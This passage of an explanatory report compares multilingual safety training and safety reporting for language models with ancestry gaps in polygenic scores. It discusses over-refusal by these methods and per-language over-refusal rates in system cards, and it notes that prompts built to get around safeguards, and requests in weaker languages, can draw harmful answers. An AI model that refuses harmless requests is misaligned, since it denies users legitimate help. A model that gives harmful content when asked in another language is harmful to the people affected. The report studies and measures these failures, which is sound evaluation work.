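| Zhao and colleagues' method | 65.5% | 79.0% |
| English preference pairs and consistency loss | 95.9% | 96.8% |

Qwen gave safe answers to 7.2% of Swahili prompts after English training alone and 92.8% with the consistency loss.

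Part of that jump may come from the scoring. When Bu and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' method to Qwen, only 4.4% of the model's Swahili answers counted as safe on this test, yet only 0.3% counted as unsafe on MultiJail. The judge for the first test also rewarded answers that follow the user's instructions, so it may have marked incoherent replies as unsafe. If so, the consistency loss could raise the score by replacing garbled Swahili with clear refusals. Some of those refusals may be in English, the only language of the training answers.

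General knowledge in English hardly changed in either model. Across 14 other languages, Qwen's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. The team applied the loss at the final layer, which gave the safest answers, but in Qwen, applying it at middle-to-late layers preserved more multilingual knowledge.

The method could cause over-refusal, which the main experiments don't measure. In every training pair, the preferred answer is safe and the other is unsafe. The consistency loss rewards similarity between translations of the same prompt but doesn't penalize similarity between different prompts. A model could therefore achieve a low consistency loss while becoming worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

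### A layer organised by meaning

*LASA* first looks for the layer where meaning matters most and language least. Its developers group the activations at each layer in two ways, by prompt (with all translations of one prompt together) and by language. They use the silhouette score to measure how cleanly the groups separate, and choose the layer with the largest value of

score for grouping by prompt − score for grouping by language

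A layer that scores 0.35 by prompt and 0.05 by language has a difference of 0.30, so it is chosen over a layer that scores 0.10 and 0.30, which has a difference of −0.20. The chosen layer was the 14th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and the 19th of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier layers, which process the input, and later layers, which prepare the output, group prompts mainly by language.

A small classifier then learns to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at that layer. When it detects harm, the system gives the model a short written warning with an instruction to refuse in the user's language. The model also goes through preference training with these notes in place. Both steps use only English, Chinese and Korean, so seven of the ten test languages are held out.

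The table gives unsafe-answer rates averaged over MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench. KTO and ORPO are ordinary forms of preference training, run on the same three languages.

| Training | Llama, ten languages | Llama, Swahili | Qwen, ten languages | Qwen, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 71.0% |
| KTO | 4.4% | 22.0% | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| ORPO | 4.7% | 25.5% | 7.0% | 50.5% |
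| LASA | 2.8% | 12.0% | 4.1% | 19.0% |

KTO alone achieved more than nine-tenths of Llama's fall from 24.7% to 2.8%, so that fall is much weaker evidence for LASA than Qwen's Swahili result. On MultiJail, LASA cut Qwen's Swahili rate from 56% to 13%, while the alternatives left it between 44% and 57%. That result is less certain because the automated judge agreed with human reviewers on only 80% of Swahili answers, compared with 96.5% across all ten languages.

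The choice of layer also mattered, since placing the classifier at Llama's final layer gave an average unsafe-answer rate of 8.0%, worse than KTO alone. The average score on knowledge, maths and conversation tests rose slightly in both models. The developers did not test for over-refusal. A false alarm from the classifier would lead fairly directly to the refusal of a harmless request, because the note is an instruction to refuse.

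### Learning from the same model in English

A model can also act as its own teacher. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, run two copies of one model on the same harmful prompt. The "student" receives only the prompt in a language such as Bengali, while the "teacher" also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English and reply in Bengali. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's, with extra weight on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs.

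The method needs translated prompts but no written answers, which also helped preserve the model's general ability. When the team gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction, Llama-3-8B's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. With the full method, it stayed at 48.2%.

The next table compares unsafe-answer rates on MultiJail in languages left out of training. "Best alternative" is the most successful competing method each team tested.

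| Method and model | Languages in training | Languages held out | No training | Best alternative | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss, Qwen2.5-7B | English and nine others (prompts only) | Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese | 8.1% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| LASA, Qwen2.5-7B | English, Chinese, Korean | Arabic, Bengali, Italian, Javanese, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese | 16.1% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
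| Self-distillation, Llama-3-8B | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese | 28.9% | 8.3% | 2.5% |

All three methods beat their competitors in held-out languages, but the rows can't be used to rank them against each other. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers in Swahili 31% of the time in Bu and colleagues' tests and 56% of the time in LASA's, though both used MultiJail prompts. Each team also ran the competing methods itself, which may have favoured its own method, since a method's inventors usually know best how to get good results from it.

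### What fine-mapping suggests

Fine-mapping separates a causal variant from its neighbours by using a population where the variants are less closely correlated. The equivalent in safety training is to teach a model what makes a request harmful instead of the cues that accompany harm in English data. Translated prompts can break the link between harm and some, but not all, of those cues.

| Cue | After translation into Swahili | Data that would separate it from harm |
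|---|---|---|
| A particular English word | Disappears | Translated harmful prompts |
| A violent topic | Stays | Harmless questions about violence |
| A short, direct command | Stays | Harmless commands of the same length |

Only harmless prompts that share the cue can help with the last two rows. Adding more languages doesn't help, just as sampling more Europeans can't separate two variants that always occur together in Europeans. This limits the consistency loss in particular, because that loss makes translations look alike whether the model has learned the concept of harm or only the topic.

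To show that a method teaches the concept, researchers would have to test the model on pairs of prompts in a held-out language. The model should refuse the harmful request in each pair and answer a harmless one with the same topic and form. It should also refuse paraphrases of the harmful request. Maths problems and other tests of general ability can't replace these tests because they don't resemble harmful requests.

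LASA's developers did test changes in wording, by replacing parts of harmful prompts with emoji. The unsafe-answer rate fell from 29% to 3% when the emoji closely matched the missing words, and from 33% to 11% when the model had to work out the meaning. So the classifier still works on a new surface form if the harm is explicit. But ordinary preference training with ORPO did at least as well on the first kind of prompt and better on the second, where it reached 4%.

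It is also unclear whether LASA uses the best layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, Balani and Panda found that layer 13 was best at separating harmful English prompts from ordinary instructions, but layer 23 was best at separating them from harmless look-alikes. LASA uses layer 19 in that model because translations cluster most tightly there, which doesn't necessarily make it the best layer for finer distinctions.

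*Who Bridges Safety?* also describes a method that trains only the internal pathways involved in refusal, which make up less than 1% of a model's parameters. As a control, the researchers trained random pathways of the same size on the same data. In Qwen3-8B, the unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 28.1% to 8.3% with the refusal pathways, but only to 26.9% with the random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 31.9% to 5.0% with the refusal pathways and to 9.0% with the random ones, so most of the benefit in that model didn't depend on finding the right pathways.

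Other methods need this kind of control. But the team located the pathways by comparing refusals of harmful prompts with ordinary answers to harmless ones, so they may have found the parts of the model that produce refusals, which aren't necessarily the parts that detect harm.

The closest existing evidence comes from Neuwinger and colleagues, who used harmless twins to improve the training data rather than introducing a new objective. A sensible next experiment would be to combine such twins with one of these objectives.

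### What transfer methods suggest

The nearest equivalent of a genetic transfer method is the classifier that Aziz and colleagues built from high-resource languages and adjusted with a few examples from the target language. They compared the version that combines several directions with one that used random directions adjusted on the same examples. The directions from high-resource languages did better in all three models at every number of examples tried, so they contained useful information beyond what the target-language examples provided.

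*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) describes a way to transfer safety behaviour from high-resource languages, such as English, to low-resource ones without further training. The method calculates a change to the model's weights that makes harmful prompts in low-resource languages produce activations like those produced by harmful prompts in high-resource ones. It uses harmless data to minimize the change's effect on ordinary answers.

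The model must already be safe in the source language. When Zhao and colleagues took the gap from Bengali instead of English, Llama's average unsafe-answer rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%, and with Swahili it rose to 44.5%. With Arabic, in which the model was already fairly safe, the rate fell to 17.0%, still far worse than the 6.0% with English. A genetic cohort can also be a poor source, but mostly because it is small and its estimates are noisy, whereas an unsafe source language teaches the model unsafe behaviour.

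The genetic methods also allow for more difference between populations. Zhao and colleagues' loss and the consistency loss have no equivalent of transPGS's correction for each variant, and they penalize any difference from English.

### Where harm differs from a causal variant

Treating English as the standard makes sense if the same things are harmful everywhere. Zhao and colleagues defend their method partly by saying that safety guidelines are universal principles, which few people would dispute in the case of bomb-making instructions.

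The right response to other requests depends on where the user lives. Advice on buying cannabis is ordinary consumer information in Canada, but following it in Singapore could lead to a prison sentence, and people in both countries may ask in English. People have to decide which requests a model should refuse. More data can't settle that question as it can settle a disagreement between geneticists about a causal variant, which is a physical fact about a chromosome. A method that enforces consistency across languages will spread the decisions in its English data to other languages, including decisions that speakers of those languages would reject. Oppong and colleagues therefore call for safety training that takes account of how different cultures express harm.

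A model also has to know the target language well enough to apply safety training from other languages. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the accuracy of LASA's classifier in Swahili rose with the model's general knowledge score in Swahili, steeply at first and then levelling off. Ifebi and colleagues found that in most failures the model had represented the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least text, it sometimes failed to detect the harm at all.

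Qwen3-8B had a different limit, which was its ability to write Swahili. After self-distillation, 63.8% of its Swahili answers on MultiJail still counted as failures, but only 6.7% were unsafe and the other 57.1% were invalid text. The model reasoned safely in English and then couldn't write a proper reply in Swahili. Unlike a population's biology, which exists before geneticists apply a European score to it, a model's Swahili comes only from its training. More Swahili text would probably help Qwen3-8B more than another safety objective.

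## How the losses are reported when scores and models are deployed

Doctors usually can't retrain the polygenic scores they receive, and most companies that build products on a language model can't retrain the model. Both depend on developers' reports of where the score or model works less well.

### Ancestry in reports and clinics

In 2021, the Polygenic Score Catalog and an American programme called the Clinical Genome Resource published reporting standards for polygenic scores. Under the standards, researchers should describe the ancestry of the people whose data they used to train a score and, separately, of the people they tested it on. A doctor can then see, for example, that nobody has tested a score on South Asian patients, but still has to decide what to do about it.

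eMERGE, a network of American medical centres, had to decide. It chose scores for ten conditions to report to patients, and gave weight to evidence from African-ancestry and Hispanic populations when choosing. It then used All of Us data to estimate the mean and spread of scores to expect in people with similar principal components to the patient's. The adjustment is

adjusted score = (raw score − expected mean) ÷ expected standard deviation

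In an invented example, two patients both have a raw score of 2.0. For people genetically similar to the first patient, the expected mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the first patient's adjusted score is 2.0. For people genetically similar to the second, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the second patient's adjusted score is 0.4. Without the adjustment, a clinic might have flagged both.

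Adjusting scores for ancestry corrects a shift in the scores but can't restore lost predictive accuracy. If a score explains 20% of a trait's variance in one group, an adjusted score of 2.0 predicts a trait value about 0.9 standard deviations above that group's average. If it explains only 5% in another group, the same adjusted score predicts a value about 0.45 standard deviations above average. Patients with this score in either group are in the top few per cent for their ancestry, but that label implies half as large a difference from average in the second group.

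### Intervals that widen with distance

Clinics could also report how uncertain each patient's score is. The method Ding and colleagues used to measure accuracy for each person produces hundreds of plausible scores per patient. Dropping the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% credible interval, which should contain the patient's true genetic value about nine times in ten.

To check this, they simulated 100 traits for everyone in the UK Biobank, so they knew the true values. Each trait had a heritability of 0.25, and 1% of variants were causal. The table compares the tenth of people genetically nearest to the white British training cohort with the tenth furthest from it.

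| | Nearest tenth | Furthest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest group | White British (96.9%) | Nigerian (80.1%) |
| Average interval width, relative to the nearest tenth | 1 | 1.8 |
| Intervals that contain the true value | 89.7% | 82.4% |

The intervals widen with distance, but not quite enough. Ding and colleagues describe them as approximately well calibrated, yet in the furthest tenth the true value falls outside them 17.6% of the time instead of 10%. If the errors are normally distributed, those intervals would need to be about a fifth wider to reach 90% coverage, which would make them roughly 2.2 times as wide as the nearest ones.

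With real data, the intervals may miss the true value more often, because the simulation gave everyone the same causal variants with the same effects. When the team instead trained scores on 5,000 people from the Nigerian and Caribbean groups, the intervals again widened with distance from the training cohort. They were slightly miscalibrated, by about the same amount at every distance.

### What an interval tells a patient

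Suppose a clinic offers extra screening to anyone whose genetic value is at least 0.5 units above average, and two patients both score 1.0. The first is genetically close to the training cohort and has an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, so even the low end is above the threshold. The second patient's interval is 1.8 times as wide, from 0.28 to 1.72, and includes values below the threshold. That patient may well be at high risk, but the score alone isn't enough to tell, and a doctor might give more weight to family history or a blood test.

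An average accuracy for the patient's ancestry group would be a poor substitute. In the Los Angeles biobank, accuracy fell with distance within every ancestry group, with correlations from −0.43 among East Asian patients to −0.85 among African American ones. A single figure for all African Americans is therefore too optimistic for those with mostly African ancestry. The 6% of patients who didn't fit any group would have no average, but they could still have an interval.

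These intervals cover only the genetic value, however. An interval for the trait itself also has to allow for everything else that affects it, and would hardly change with distance. Take a trait with a genetic variance of 0.25 and a non-genetic variance of 0.75. If the standard deviation of the genetic uncertainty is 0.25 for a near patient and 0.45 for a far one, the totals are:

- near: √(0.75 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.90
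- far: √(0.75 + 0.45²) ≈ 0.98

The interval for the trait is only about 8% wider for a patient genetically far from the training population than for one close to it, although the interval for the genetic part of the trait is 80% wider. Patients who mistake the genetic interval for the trait interval will think the score predicts their future health much better than it does.

### Results by language in system cards

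AI developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate results for seven languages, on both harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the card's harmless-response rates converted to unsafe-answer rates.

| Language | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
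| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

All these rates are low, but reporting unsafe answers alongside over-refusals shows a pattern. Arabic had about a seventh of English's rate of unsafe answers and three times its rate of over-refusal, which looks more like a different threshold for refusing than a better or worse ability to recognise harm. The card also suggests that the balance of caution differs slightly between languages. The ranking of languages isn't stable across models, since the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English and least safe in Korean.

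Across seven languages, Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses 99.64% of the time, with a margin of error of 0.05 percentage points. English was 0.53 points below that average, about ten times the margin. The margin describes the precision of the average, not how much individual languages differ from it, and the system card gives no error bars for individual languages.

The test was also so easy that it couldn't reveal small gaps between languages. Anthropic calls it nearly saturated and built a harder one with 140,000 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of harmless English requests in the ordinary test but 8.50% in the harder one. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so the card can't show whether the model would have done better or worse in other languages.

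Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, covers the same seven languages but gives only pooled figures for these tests. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model), 5.33% of responses to harmful requests counted as unsafe. If the languages were weighted equally, the unsafe rate could be 5.33% in every language, or 37% in one and zero in the other six. The card gives no evidence of such an extreme. Anthropic attributes most of the difference from its previous model to requests about illegal drugs, and it grades the answers strictly.

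With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, the unsafe-answer rate fell to 0.47%. The pooled figures don't show whether the prompt helps as much in Arabic as in English. They show more about over-refusal, which was 0% without the prompt and therefore zero in every language tested. With the prompt it was 0.34%, so if the languages were weighted equally, the rate in any one language could not have exceeded about 2.4%.

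The seven languages in the safety tests are also far fewer than people use. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by hilaryan, reports that Anthropic studied conversations in the 20 most common languages on its chat product for separate research on the values its models express. At least 13 of those languages are missing from the safety tests in the two cards. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores on test questions in Swahili and Yoruba, two more languages that the safety tests leave out. The Yoruba scores are consistently lower than the Hindi or Swahili scores, so Yoruba is an obvious candidate for a safety test.

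### A joint test by national institutes

Government institutes have tested some lower-resource languages themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise with bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The exercise aimed to build a shared, better way to test models across languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

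*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts, 400 of them from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Some languages had only part of the set.

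Human reviewers judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of English, but the gaps were larger for some kinds of request. For prompts designed to get around the safeguards, acceptability fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one of the models. For requests about private information, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

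Vij and colleagues anonymise the two models in the results, so a company choosing between them can't tell which was safer in Swahili, where they differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. The main measures also don't measure over-refusal. The institutes recorded how often the models refused and whether refusals offered reasons or lawful alternatives, but some prompts were harmless, so an overall refusal rate mixes justified refusals with mistaken ones.

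The exercise also showed how much a language's reported figure depends on the judge. An AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the AI judge had accepted a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. These disagreements are as large as the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure.

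The institutes added a "not applicable" label for replies that fit neither category. For example, one model answered a Telugu question about a person's parents with a garbled passage, partly in English, about an American film star. Local law can also make a prompt invalid. The Cantonese reviewers judged replies by Canadian rules, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a request to infringe it was no longer harmful.

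Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, lists subjective grading and imperfect translation among the exercise's main findings. Vij and colleagues recommend repeated runs because their results come from one run per language.

### The average and the weakest language

If a polygenic score works badly for people in Lagos, they bear the consequences. Nobody chooses their genome to make a score fail, so the score's failure in Lagos doesn't make it less reliable for a patient in London. It makes sense to report accuracy separately for each group of patients, so that each patient can look up the figure that applies to them.

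Over-refusal is similar, because nobody chooses a language in order to have a harmless question refused, so a Hindi speaker needs to know the over-refusal rate in Hindi. But people can choose a language to get a harmful answer, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they can exploit gaps between languages. The victims may speak any language, so a model's safety against deliberate misuse depends heavily on its weakest language, even for people who never use that language.

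An average can lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. In an invented example, a model receives 95% of its harmful requests in English, 4% in Hindi and 1% in Yoruba.

| | English | Hindi | Yoruba | Average, weighted by use | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 2% | 20% | 1.23% | 20% |
| After halving the English rate | 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 0.76% | 20% |
| After repairing Yoruba | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1.05% | 2% |

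The English improvement lowers the average more but leaves the weakest language unchanged. Many research surveys weight languages equally, which gives Yoruba more influence on the average but can still hide a severe failure, such as Apertus-v1.5's on localised requests in Hausa.

When many languages are tested with few prompts each, the weakest language will look bad partly by chance. If a model's true failure rate were 5% in each of 60 languages, with 200 independent prompts per language, the worst observed rate would typically be about 9%. Developers should therefore retest the apparent worst language on new prompts before reporting its result.

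The figure can also overstate the danger if the model writes the language too poorly for its unsafe answers to be much use.

A report can identify the weakest language only among those it tested. The seven languages Anthropic tested all have far more written text than Hausa or Yoruba, so the highest unsafe-answer rate among them may be well below the rate in an untested language. A developer that publishes its highest rate should list the languages tested, much as geneticists list the ancestries in a test sample.
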